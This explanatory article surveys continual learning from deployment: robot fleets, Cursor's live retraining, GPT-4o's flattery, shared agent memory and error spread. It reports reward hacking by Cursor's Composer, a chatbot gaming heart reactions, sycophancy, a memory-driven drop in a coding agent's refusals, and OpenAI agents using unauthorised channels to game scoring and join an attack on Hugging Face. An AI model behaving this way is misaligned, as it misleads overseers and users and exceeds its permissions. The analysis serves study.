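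Another limitation they list is that the method doesn't explicitly model safety. When the reward depends only on how the episode ends, an attempt that nearly knocks the kettle over and then succeeds gets the same reward as a careful one.

### Copying successes, choosing by failures

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) reports on a larger fleet and a simpler learning rule. In this approach, called Collective Experience Learning, the policy learns to copy movements from the robots' own successes, and the failures determine which of those successes it trains on most.

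The robots needed human teaching before this could work. On phone packaging, a ten-step task that takes two to three minutes, a policy trained on demonstrations succeeded in only 1.7% of attempts. Human takeovers across the fleet raised that to 79.2%. After that, people only marked each attempt as a success or a failure, reset the scene and monitored safety.

Suppose a robot is closing the box and the lid topples over. The system takes about the last three seconds of pictures and joint positions, leaving out the final third of a second because it may show only the aftermath. It searches all the robots' stored successes for the ten most similar stretches. The search can allow for differences in speed, so a successful robot may have taken up to twice as long over the same movement. The system then adds a second of movement before and after each match. It never uses the failed robot's movements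 as examples to copy.

Each stored chunk of successful movement has a weight that determines how often the learner trains on it. After each failure that finds a match, the weight changes as follows:

new weight = 0.88 × old weight + share of the chunk that lies in a selected stretch

A chunk starts with a weight of 0.5. If the lid failure selects it completely, its weight rises to 1.44, while an unselected chunk's weight falls to 0.44. The learner then practises the lid movement about three times as often as the unselected chunk. If lids stop toppling, the extra weight fades.

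The researchers use a simplified model to explain why this should help. In the model, a task consists of independent stages, and an attempt succeeds only if every stage does. If stage k fails with probability φₖ, the gain from one small training step on a successful example of that stage is proportional to φₖ². Practising a stage that fails 20% of the time therefore helps 16 times as much as practising one that fails 5% of the time. They assume that practising one stage doesn't interfere with another and that the search picks out the stages that fail most.

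In a test with 16 robots, the full method reached 86.7% on phone packaging. When the learner copied all successes equally, it reached 64.2%, well below the policy's 79.2% before this training. These results support the full method, but they also call for caution about the researchers' proof that copying successes equally should improve a policy. The proof covers one small step on fresh data from the current policy, while the real learner took many steps on data partly produced by earlier versions.

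With 96 robots, success on phone packaging rose to 98.3%. Average success across five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. The policies also beat six people who did the same tasks by operating a robot remotely. The operators averaged 75% on phone packaging, though two of them managed 19 out of 20. Packing a phone through a robot is much harder than packing it by hand, so this doesn't show that the robots pack better than people.

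The comparison with other learning methods is also uneven. An earlier reward-based method called RECAP reached 75.0% on phone packaging, but it trained on fewer than 1,500 episodes, 458 of them new, while the 96-robot run collected 9,834 episodes.

The search can miss mistakes made well before a failure, a weakness that Wang and colleagues' critic was designed to avoid. If a lid won't close because the robot put the charger in badly a minute earlier, the last three seconds show only the lid, so the fleet will practise closing lids instead of inserting chargers. The method also needs at least one robot to have got past the difficulty, because it can only copy movements that have worked.

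### When pooling makes a policy worse

Small fleets often lost ground. Every policy in the table faced 120 attempts on two robots that had supplied no training data.

| Robots in training | Phone packaging | Phone charging | Stool assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fleet training | 79.2% | 60.0% | 81.7% |
| 2 | – | 40.0% | – |
| 4 | 50.8% | 90.0% | – |
| 8 | 70.8% | 95.0% | 75.0% |
| 16 | 86.7% | 97.5% | 92.5% |
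| 32 | 92.5% | – | 93.3% |
| 64 | 95.0% | – | – |
| 96 | 98.3% | – | – |

After training with eight robots, the policy did worse than before on both phone packaging and stool assembly, though with only 120 attempts per policy, either drop could be chance. The fall to 50.8% with four robots and the fall in phone charging with two are too large to be chance. So the method made the policy worse with a few robots and better with many. The researchers suggest that a small fleet's successes may not cover the variety of its failures, so the search returns poor matches.

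Training on human corrections from a single robot lowered performance even more. The success rate for stool assembly fell from 63.3% after demonstrations to 1.7% after HG-DAgger training on one robot, perhaps because the policy had adapted to one workstation and one operator's habits. The rate reached 80.0% with eight robots but fell back to 63.3% with 16. More robots don't always help, especially if there aren't enough people to supervise them well.

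Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so a fleet of 96 had about six times as much experience as a fleet of 16. It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit came from having more data and how much from having more varied data. Running 16 robots for six times as long would help separate the two. The gain from 64 to 96 robots is also small enough to be chance.

### How often to send new weights

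A shorter interval between updates isn't always better either. The researchers varied it on phone packaging with 16 robots:

| Training steps between updates | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 75.0% |
| 500 | 86.7% |
| 1,500 | 80.0% |

When the intervals between policy updates are long, the robots keep making mistakes that training has already corrected, and the new data come from an outdated policy. The researchers suggest that when the intervals are very short, too little experience accumulates under each version.

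A rough calculation makes that plausible. A training run took seven to eight hours and was scheduled for up to 10,000 steps. If the learner used all of them, 100 steps took about four and a half minutes. Robots in the 96-robot run needed about four minutes per phone, including the pause for a reset. Each robot would have packed about one phone with each version if a new one arrived every 100 steps, and five or six if it arrived every 500.

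The gap between 75.0% and 86.7% is probably more than luck in the test attempts, but the gap between 80.0% and 86.7% may not be. A second training run with the same setting might also give a different policy. The best interval doesn't carry over directly to other systems. *SOP* used 25 steps and *Learning while Deploying* used 50, but their learners worked differently, and a step may take more or less time. The test is still evidence against always sending out new weights to a fleet as soon as they are ready.

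### Faults that leave no trace

The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30. Twenty-two robots had a total of 30 faults, including network failures, full computer memory and trouble with joints, batteries and sensors. Some faults affected several robots at once, so the researchers group the 30 faults into 19 events, or one every 22 minutes. The robots lost only 1.3% of their working time to faults, because the system restarted the software of each affected robot while the others kept working.

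The robots also worked at very different speeds, with some completing 45 episodes and others 222. If every update had waited for one episode from each robot, the fleet would have collected only about a third as much data, according to a calculation from the recorded times. Letting robots work independently avoids this loss, but messages can then arrive late or out of order.

One kind of late message could silently corrupt training. The robots send pictures to a server and wait for movements in return. Suppose a robot's control program crashes after sending a picture of a nearly finished box. Someone clears the bench, a new program starts, and the camera now shows an empty box. Then the reply to the old picture arrives, with a command for the arm to push down the lid.

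If the new program carries out that movement, the arm acts on a scene that no longer exists. If it saves the movement with the new picture, the record wrongly shows pushing down a lid as the right response to an empty box. The file looks normal, and no program stops. If the episode later ends in success, the policy is trained to copy the false pair, and the next update spreads the effect to every robot.

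To prevent this, the system gives each control program a unique ID when it starts and attaches that ID to every request and reply, so a new program can discard replies meant for the previous one. If a fault interrupts an episode, the system also discards the partial record. These checks catch data that belong to the wrong program, but they do not detect when an operator has marked a success as a failure or when a camera has slipped.

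### What people still do

In Collective Experience Learning, the robots produce the movements, but people still handle the label and reset that each episode needs. The 96 robots finished about 24 episodes a minute, except between noon and one o'clock, when the whole fleet stopped while the operators ate. *SOP* and *Learning while Deploying* also relied on people to take over when a robot was in trouble. Human attention can therefore limit a larger fleet before the number of robots does, although automatic scoring could remove part of the human work.

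All three studies used AgiBot robots and had authors from the company. The largest was a joint project with Tsinghua University and Infinigence AI, and all of its robots worked at one site. The developers ran these trials themselves and chose the tasks and test conditions. The trials show that a fleet can improve within hours when people prepare its work and judge the results. The longest training run lasted about a working day, so the results don't show whether a policy would keep improving over months of ordinary use.

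### Slower updates on the road

Vehicle companies report much slower update cycles. Tesla began widely releasing version 12.3 of its driver-assistance software in March 2024, followed by version 13 around December 2024 and version 14 in October 2025, with smaller releases in between. According to Waymo's February 2024 statement on its first software recall, two of its robotaxis in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other on 11 December 2023. Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December and finished on 12 January, 32 days after the collisions.

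Release dates don't give the full cycle time, because some of the driving data in a new version may be many months old. A repair for one known fault can also take less time than a routine release. Even so, the cycle is far longer than for robots that fetch new weights between two attempts at folding a shirt.

Much of the difference comes from what a bad update can do and how hard it is to detect. On a bench, a worse policy spoils a phone box, and 120 attempts are enough to reveal a fall from 79% to 51%. A car company has to detect changes in the rate of events that may happen once in a million miles. If a new version doubled that rate, 100,000 miles of test driving would most likely include no such event.

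## How software agents are retrained on live use

Software companies can retrain their models much faster than car makers can, because a poor suggestion in a text editor usually wastes only a few seconds and the user's reaction often shows immediately whether it was any good. A software agent has no camera or force sensor to check its work, so the feedback comes from records of what users do next, such as whether they keep its code, undo it or write back to complain.

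Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains two of its models on such records. The simpler one, Tab, completes code as a programmer writes it. It runs whenever the user types or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). If the model's confidence is high enough, the editor shows a suggestion, which the user can accept by pressing Tab.

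### Learning when to suggest nothing

Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to stay out of the way. Jain explains this with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user will accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing the suggestion therefore raises the expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

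Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning. The model's choices are partly random, so in similar situations it sometimes shows a suggestion and sometimes doesn't. Training favours whichever choice received the higher reward.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but were interrupted less often. If they had previously accepted 30 of 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70.

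### A new checkpoint every five hours

Cursor's other model, Composer, takes on whole jobs. A user describes what they want, and Composer reads files, edits them and runs commands. Most of its training takes place in simulated coding sessions, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes in detail. But it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer, so Cursor has added a loop that learns from real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described it in March 2026, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*:

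1. Users work with the current checkpoint, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these sessions.
2. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including jobs taken from its own engineers' work.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor deploys the checkpoint.

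The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions a day. That is still slow compared with the robots that fetched new weights within seconds. User reactions are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of them, and testing also takes time. Sending the weights probably isn't the main obstacle. Composer 2 has about a trillion weights, but during its simulated training each update changed them so little that Cursor could compress the differences to a few gigabytes.

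To measure the effect of live training, Cursor ran an A/B test, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. It reported these changes for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These are the company's own figures. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting levels, the number of users or the margins of error. The first two measures also seem close to the reactions the model trained on, so they are weaker evidence than an independent check of the code would be.

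### Why old reactions can mislead

Data are on-policy when they come from the version of the model being trained. The policy gradient calculation depends on on-policy data because it averages over the actions the current version would take. After an update, the existing data are no longer on-policy, because they record what the previous version did.

Suppose the old version answered unclear requests with code 90% of the time and with a question 10% of the time, and the new version does the opposite. The old records contain few questions, so the trainers can learn little from them about how users react to questions. They could compensate by counting each recorded question nine times, but then a few unusual users would strongly influence the result.

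Old records can also cause overcorrection, as old readings did with the gripper. If users complained that the previous version asked too few questions, and an update has already fixed this, more training on the same complaints will make the model ask too many. Jackson and colleagues want fresh data for a similar reason. They say off-policy training makes a behaviour more likely to go past the point where it helps. Tab has a shorter cycle than Composer. Jain says deploying a new version and gathering users' reactions to it takes one and a half to two hours in total.

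Meta has measured how much fresher training data helps its chatbots, which play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same checkpoint, one on recent conversations with the latest model and the other on conversations with earlier models. In a live test, the copy trained on recent data scored 10.6% higher on engagement depth, which measures how much people use the characters if they use them at all. It scored 1.6% higher on engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people use them.

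Both copies wrote new replies during training, so the experiment shows the harm from using out-of-date conversations but not from using out-of-date actions. Recent conversations may also have been more useful because they matched what users currently wanted to talk about.

### Two gaps in Composer's reward

Fresh data don't help if the reward measures the wrong thing. Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues report two cases from the live loop.

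Cursor's coding agent, Composer, reads files and runs commands through formatted instructions called tool calls. Cursor discarded training examples in which Composer wrote an invalid call, so those examples could never bring a negative reward. As a result, Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen even though no one rewards a broken call. On one kind of hard task, the model writes a valid call 98% of the time and a broken one 2% of the time. Most of the valid attempts fail and get a negative reward, so training makes them less likely. Since the probabilities must add up to 100%, broken calls become more likely. Training doesn't correct this, because examples with broken calls are missing from the training data. Jackson and colleagues write that the model broke its calls deliberately, but this process doesn't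 require intention.

They fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. They don't say how they noticed it.

In the other case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking the user to clarify the request. Cursor wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking more questions never became a disadvantage, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor's staff saw the decline in their monitoring data and changed the reward function, which stabilised the rate.

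A reward of zero for doing nothing works well for Tab because the programmer carries on typing, but when an agent does nothing, the job remains undone.

A model can increase the share of its edits that stay in the code by avoiding risky ones. Suppose users ask for 80 easy edits, of which 95% stay, and 20 risky ones, of which half stay. Overall, 86% of the edits stay. If the model asks questions instead of attempting any of the risky edits, the figure rises to 95%, although users get less done. There is no evidence that avoiding risky edits explains Cursor's reported gain of 2.28%, but because it can raise the figure, a company also needs to track how often the model makes edits.

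### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues consider reward hacking a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, since a model can exploit flaws anywhere in the system that collects and scores the data. They also argue that it is harder to sustain. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users trying to finish their work will object, which alerts developers to the flaw the model exploited.

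Cursor's own two cases support this only in part. The broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but Cursor was throwing those examples away. In the other case, it was Cursor's staff who noticed the fall in editing. Staff can catch hacks in simulated training too. The Composer 2 report says that Cursor's researchers noticed during training that the model had begun to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal. They say they add extra rewards when they see such behaviour.

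Users also can't object in time to a fault that shows up late, like the warehouse's crushed goods. Composer usually gets feedback on an edit within an hour of suggesting it, probably long before anyone finds a security hole in the edit. Jackson and colleagues expect that longer tasks will produce less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should expose more faults, though not those that take months to appear.

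Users sometimes reward the hack itself. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's chatbot to earn more "love" reactions, the hearts users can attach to a message. Because only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, they trained a separate network to predict which replies would get one, and used its predictions as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety.

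They tested two strengths of this reward, each on at least a million user messages. The stronger version received 28% more hearts than the original chatbot. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. In some conversations it said goodbye turn after turn. People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one.

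The chatbot had also become more cheerful, which may account for most of the extra hearts. This version scored best on the live test's main measure, so the test didn't expose the needless goodbyes as a failure. The researchers found them by reading the replies. The weaker version received 9.7% more hearts and didn't repeat its goodbyes, so a smaller weight on the users' reactions limited the problem.

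Cursor's claim therefore holds for faults that users notice, dislike and respond to in a way that reaches the training data. Code that won't run often meets all three conditions, while flattery often fails at least one.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version praised and agreed with people too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of what had happened, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

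OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, including some to the model's memory and training data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Made-up scores show how an extra reward can do this. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.71 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. A modest shift in the weights can therefore change which answer the training favours. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

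The tests before release generally looked good, but none specifically measured flattery. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on their impressions alone. It went ahead because of the positive signals from users, although user approval had also helped to cause the flattery. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision.

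The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI's monitoring had shown that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation) to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other signals, that weekend, so wide use helped reveal the problem. People may enjoy a flattering reply but come to dislike a chatbot that flatters them all the time, and a rating of one reply doesn't measure that later dislike.

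OpenAI's loop was also slower than Cursor's. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. A company with a five-hour cycle could have deployed about 14 new checkpoints between Thursday and Sunday night. If each one had learned from approval of the one before, the flattery could have increased while staff were still working out what was wrong.

### A more cautious use of ratings

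Nie and colleagues found other reasons not to train directly on thumbs-up ratings. Users often don't rate a helpful clarifying question but do rate the final answer, so a network that predicts ratings learns to score long answers above questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when compliments and good wishes are common. Meta therefore used predicted ratings only to help choose examples for the model to imitate.

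The other rewards still caused trouble. A network trained on user conversations scored replies from the twelfth version of the character model higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but a network trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. In this case, live use did reveal that the model had been trained to score well on a flawed reward network. Meta now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning sign.

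Even a corrected reward may not remove a bad habit. In one experiment, researchers deleted all emojis from the replies before scoring them, so using emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The model tends to copy the style of earlier messages in a conversation, and those messages already contained emojis.

### How common the practice is

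Training on records of live use is fairly common, but few companies say they send the results back to users within hours. In September 2025, Jain called Cursor's approach unusual because most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to judge answers, and released a new model only every few months. Meta's character models also learned from live conversations, but Meta deployed only eight versions in the nine months after the public launch.

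Researchers at Princeton have built a system for people who run an agent on their own computers. The system trains the agent's model in the background, using what happens after each action, according to Neurohive's *OpenClaw-RL*. If only one person uses that model, a bad lesson won't spread to anyone else, but the model has far less experience to learn from.

Even at Cursor, much of users' influence on the models is indirect. In a 2026 talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), a speaker from the company said that user feedback helps it write better tests and harder training tasks for the next model to practise on. Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, as for Composer 2. AI Engineer also summarises a talk in which a speaker named Malde argued that the training signal in everyday use is currently wasted. Companies don't have to disclose how they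 train their models, so some may be running fast loops that outsiders don't know about.

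## How agents share experience without retraining

Cursor takes about five hours to turn its users' reactions into new weights. A loop that shares notes can be much faster, because a language model bases each reply on the text it is given. An agent that has just read the note about dates on the customs form can fill in its next form differently.

Agents can leave several kinds of material for later use. A stored case records one earlier task and what the agent did. A note or rule is a lesson drawn from such cases. A skill is code that an agent wrote once and can run again. Agents working at the same time can also message each other.

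### One trip round the notes loop

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, built a memory that goes through the whole cycle without human help. Applied to the customs form, it would work like this:

1. Attempt. The agent fills in the form and the website rejects it.
2. Judge. A language model reads the record of the attempt and decides whether it succeeded. It has no answer key.
3. Summarise. A model turns the record into a few short notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the lesson itself. Successes provide strategies and failures provide warnings.
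4. Store. The system adds the notes to its memory and leaves the old ones in place.
5. Retrieve. When a new task arrives, the system searches the memory for the most similar earlier tasks.
6. Reuse. The notes from those tasks go into the agent's instructions before it starts.

The researchers tested this on WebArena, a set of tasks on web shops, a forum and other sites. The memory started empty and filled as the agent worked through the tasks. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the underlying model, memory raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% and cut the average number of steps per task from 9.7 to 8.3. Two other models gained 7.2 and 4.6 percentage points. On the shopping tasks, the success rate was 46.5% with notes from successes alone and 49.7% when the memory also included warnings from failures.

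The judge is the obvious weak point, since it was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. If 40 of 100 attempts succeed and the judge is equally accurate on successes and failures, it will label about 29 successes and 16 failures as successes, so more than a third of the "proven" strategies will come from failed attempts. But when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, the agent's success rate hardly changed. A strategy from a failed attempt may still be mostly sound, and the agent can ignore a note that doesn't fit.

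### From one memory to many readers

ReasoningBank's notes served a single agent. *Agent KB* (2025) describes a knowledge base that several agents can use, but leaves for future work a way to update its strategies automatically based on later results.

In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), Weng, Antoniades and colleagues tested what sharing adds. Their agents write software and also rewrite the program that gives their own language model its tools and sets the order of work. In each round, two agents pool their earlier changes to their own code, along with the log and result of a task each failed to solve. Both agents read the whole pool and then rewrite their own code. The system throws away new versions that don't run or can't do basic coding.

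For comparison, the researchers ran a system in which each agent saw only its own history. Both systems produced the same number of agents and used the same sequence of models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the best agent solved 71.0% with sharing and 56.7% without it. The researchers identified nine tools that drove the improvements. The best agent with sharing had eight of them, while the best without it had five, although other agents in its population had already discovered the other four. The two systems also chose which agents to build on differently, so sharing may not explain the whole gap.

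Sharing also helped agents repair bugs. When Weng and colleagues put a bug into one agent's program, an agent working alone needed an average of 5 rounds to fix it, while one paired with a healthy partner needed 1.4. They ran only five trials, and in each the healthy partner had a working version of the broken part. Two agents with the same bug would have had no such example to learn from.

### Errors copied from stored cases

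An agent with a memory may also repeat past mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents, each with its own memory of stored cases. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's answer resembled the stored answer. The researchers call this experience following, and it helps when the stored answer is right but does harm when it is wrong.

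The researchers compared four rules for what to store. The fixed memory held only the initial cases. For the strictest rule, they checked each result against the correct answer, to imitate a careful human reviewer.

| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every case | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Cases that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
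| Cases with correct results | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents did clearly worse when they stored everything than when they learned nothing. To find out why, Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same stored cases but replaced its earlier answers with the correct paths. The agent did better with the corrected cases, and the version that stored everything fell further behind the corrected one as it completed more tasks. So mistakes in the stored answers caused at least part of the harm.

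Deleting bad cases helps if their results are judged accurately. The researchers removed a case once the agent had used it several times with poor average results. Accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3% to 67.7% when they judged those results against the correct answers, but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged them, perhaps because it removed useful cases.

This makes judging look more important than it did in ReasoningBank. One possible reason is that Xiong's agents received complete earlier answers to imitate, while ReasoningBank's agents received general advice and had to work out what to do.

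General advice doesn't reliably fix the problem, though. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe how an error can return after the note containing it is deleted. For example, a shopping agent might store the rule "the first search result is usually the right one", follow it for a while, and save records of those purchases in its memory. If someone then deletes the rule, the records remain. The next time the agent draws lessons from them, it finds many purchases of the first result, some of them successful, and may write the same rule again. The researchers call this error reproduction. They found links between earlier and later rules that fit this explanation but don't prove it.

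They also compared ways of storing experience, using three open models on simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. After ten rounds of learning, agents that kept only records of what they did had an average success rate of 53.5% across the nine combinations of model and type of task. Agents that kept only rules averaged 49.0%, and those that kept both averaged 49.3%. The best design, which averaged 59.9%, kept the records and wrote fresh guidance for each task, then discarded it. This design also learned when to skip the guidance, so discarding it may not be the only reason for the gain.

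In ReasoningBank's tests, by contrast, general notes worked better than complete records. The models and tasks were different, and over repeated rounds a wrong rule has more chances to affect the records the agent uses to write its next rules.

### Lessons that work for the wrong reason

A stored lesson can also be harmful when it accurately describes what earned a good score. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that remembered its past conversations and ratings. Every ten rounds, they checked its answers to ten test requests. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it became much worse. They found in the logs that shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. That single conversation led it to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings, which is reward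 hacking without any retraining.

Useful experience can also make an agent less cautious. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent gather strategies from three rounds of ordinary software problems. When these strategies were added to its instructions, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

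Skills carry flaws in the same way. In one of the team's examples, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer data and later used it on medical data. The tool looked for a fixed list of details, so it left in ages and postcodes, which can help identify a patient. In 25 test cases built around known kinds of security flaw, agents first got a task that gave them a reason to write a tool, then a riskier task where they could reuse it. Averaged over eight models, they handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. In some cases the tool was faulty, and in others the agent used a sound tool carelessly.

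None of these faults needed an attacker, but people can also plant harmful content deliberately in material that agents share.

### How far a faulty note spreads

Xiong, Shao, Wang and their colleagues measured errors inside one agent's memory. If other agents read that memory, each error can spread to them. A simple model from epidemiology shows what determines whether it does.

Suppose N agents pass notes to each other, and h of them currently hold a faulty one. Each holder passes it to b others per hour. Holders also lose it at a rate c, meaning that a share c of them correct the note each hour. Then:

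change in h per hour = b·h·(1 − h/N) − c·h

The bracket is the share of agents that don't have the note yet. At first it is close to 1, so h is multiplied by about e^(b − c) each hour. The note spreads if b is greater than c and dies out if b is smaller. An agent holds the note for an average of 1/c hours, so early on it passes the note to an average of b/c others before correcting it. This ratio corresponds to the loop gain.

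With 1,000 agents, b = 0.5 and c = 0.2, each holder passes the note to 2.5 others, and the number of holders at first doubles about every 2.3 hours. Growth stops at N·(1 − c/b), or 600 agents, where new copies and corrections balance. The table compares this with two cases in which someone triples the correction rate to 0.6.

| Hour | No change | Faster correction from hour 10 | Faster correction from hour 30 |
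|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| 20 | 241 | 7 | 241 |
| 30 | 559 | 2 | 559 |
| 40 | 598 | 1 | 74 |
| 50 | 600 | 0 | 22 |

The same measure works in both cases, but by hour 30 more than half the agents have already acted on the faulty note. These figures are averages. If only one agent holds the note at the start, it has a 40% chance (c/b) of disappearing by luck before it spreads widely.

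Correct notes follow the same equation, so if the agents exchange fewer notes, useful lessons slow down as much as faulty ones. It is better for readers to check the notes. If they reject 70% of faulty notes, b falls from 0.5 to 0.15 for those notes, which is below c, while correct notes can still spread at nearly full speed. Checking works less well if all the agents run the same model, because readers will often accept the writer's mistakes.

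The model also assumes that any agent is equally likely to read any other. In practice, one agent may have hundreds of readers while another has none, so a mistake by the first matters far more. If all the agents read one central file, a faulty entry reaches them as soon as they open it, but a single deletion also removes it for everyone. The error may still return, because an agent can derive the same rule again from its records. Correction is harder when the agents belong to different companies. Reid and colleagues point out that a company can act on a whole system if it governs every agent in it, but not if its agents deal with other companies' agents.

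### A message board nobody had planned

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to share messages and files. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents to test several models' hacking skills. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, examined the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

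OpenAI states that the models "communicated through unauthorized channels". According to its technical report, the main driver was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

The test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents began looking for ways to get a passing score anyway, and told each other what they found. Together they reached results that none could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that gave the others information.

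One of the claims they shared was wrong. The agents concluded from a research paper about the test that the scoring program would check how they had obtained an answer and reject any not found in the intended way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built this check, so the agents could have passed with answers they already had. Instead, most of their activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack began was aimed at getting round the supposed check. The attack grew out of that work, and its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scoring program worked.

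The agents didn't know exactly how the scoring worked, so they couldn't easily test the claim, and hearing it from more agents added no evidence. About ten hours after the board began, the agent that had started it passed its research, including this claim, to a newcomer, which became the main coordinator. While it was active, the coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and other agents passed on parts of their assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. A model of spread that treats all agents alike would not capture how much depended on this one.

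The incident also doesn't provide a value for b. More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of its first message, but part of the later growth came from new groups of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. METR's counts are also approximate, because its datasets lack a small part of the communication and its staff had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

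## When repeated learning corrects errors and when it amplifies them

A wrong note spreads if agents pass it on faster than they correct it. Retraining has a similar threshold, but an error can grow without any agent passing it on, because each model influences the data the next model learns from.

Some predictions influence the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls these predictions performative and gives the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will fail to repay. If the model rates someone as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. Traffic forecasts and video recommendations are performative too.

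In a hypothetical example, 6% of a group would default if the bank predicted no risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.4 points to the actual default rate. The bank first predicts 6%, and 8.4% default. It retrains and predicts 8.4%, and 9.36% default. After a few more rounds of retraining, the prediction and the outcome both settle at 10%.

Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable because retraining it on the data it generates produces the same model. The bank's prediction was 4 points away from 10%, then 1.6, then 0.64, so the loop gain is 0.4. The final prediction is accurate, but four of every ten defaults happen only because the bank predicted them.

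### When retraining settles down

In their general version, a company deploys a model, collects the data that result, finds the model with the lowest average loss on those data, and deploys that one. Whether this settles down depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity (ε) limits how much the data change when the model changes. If the model's weights move by a distance d, the data shift by at most ε·d. The shift is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points have to move to turn one dataset into the other.
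- Curvature (γ) describes how sharply the loss bends upwards around the best model. The slope of the loss has to change by at least γ for each unit of distance. Mathematicians call a loss with this property strongly convex.
- Smoothness (L) is the most that the slope can change when either the model or a data point moves by one unit.

The main theorem is that retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

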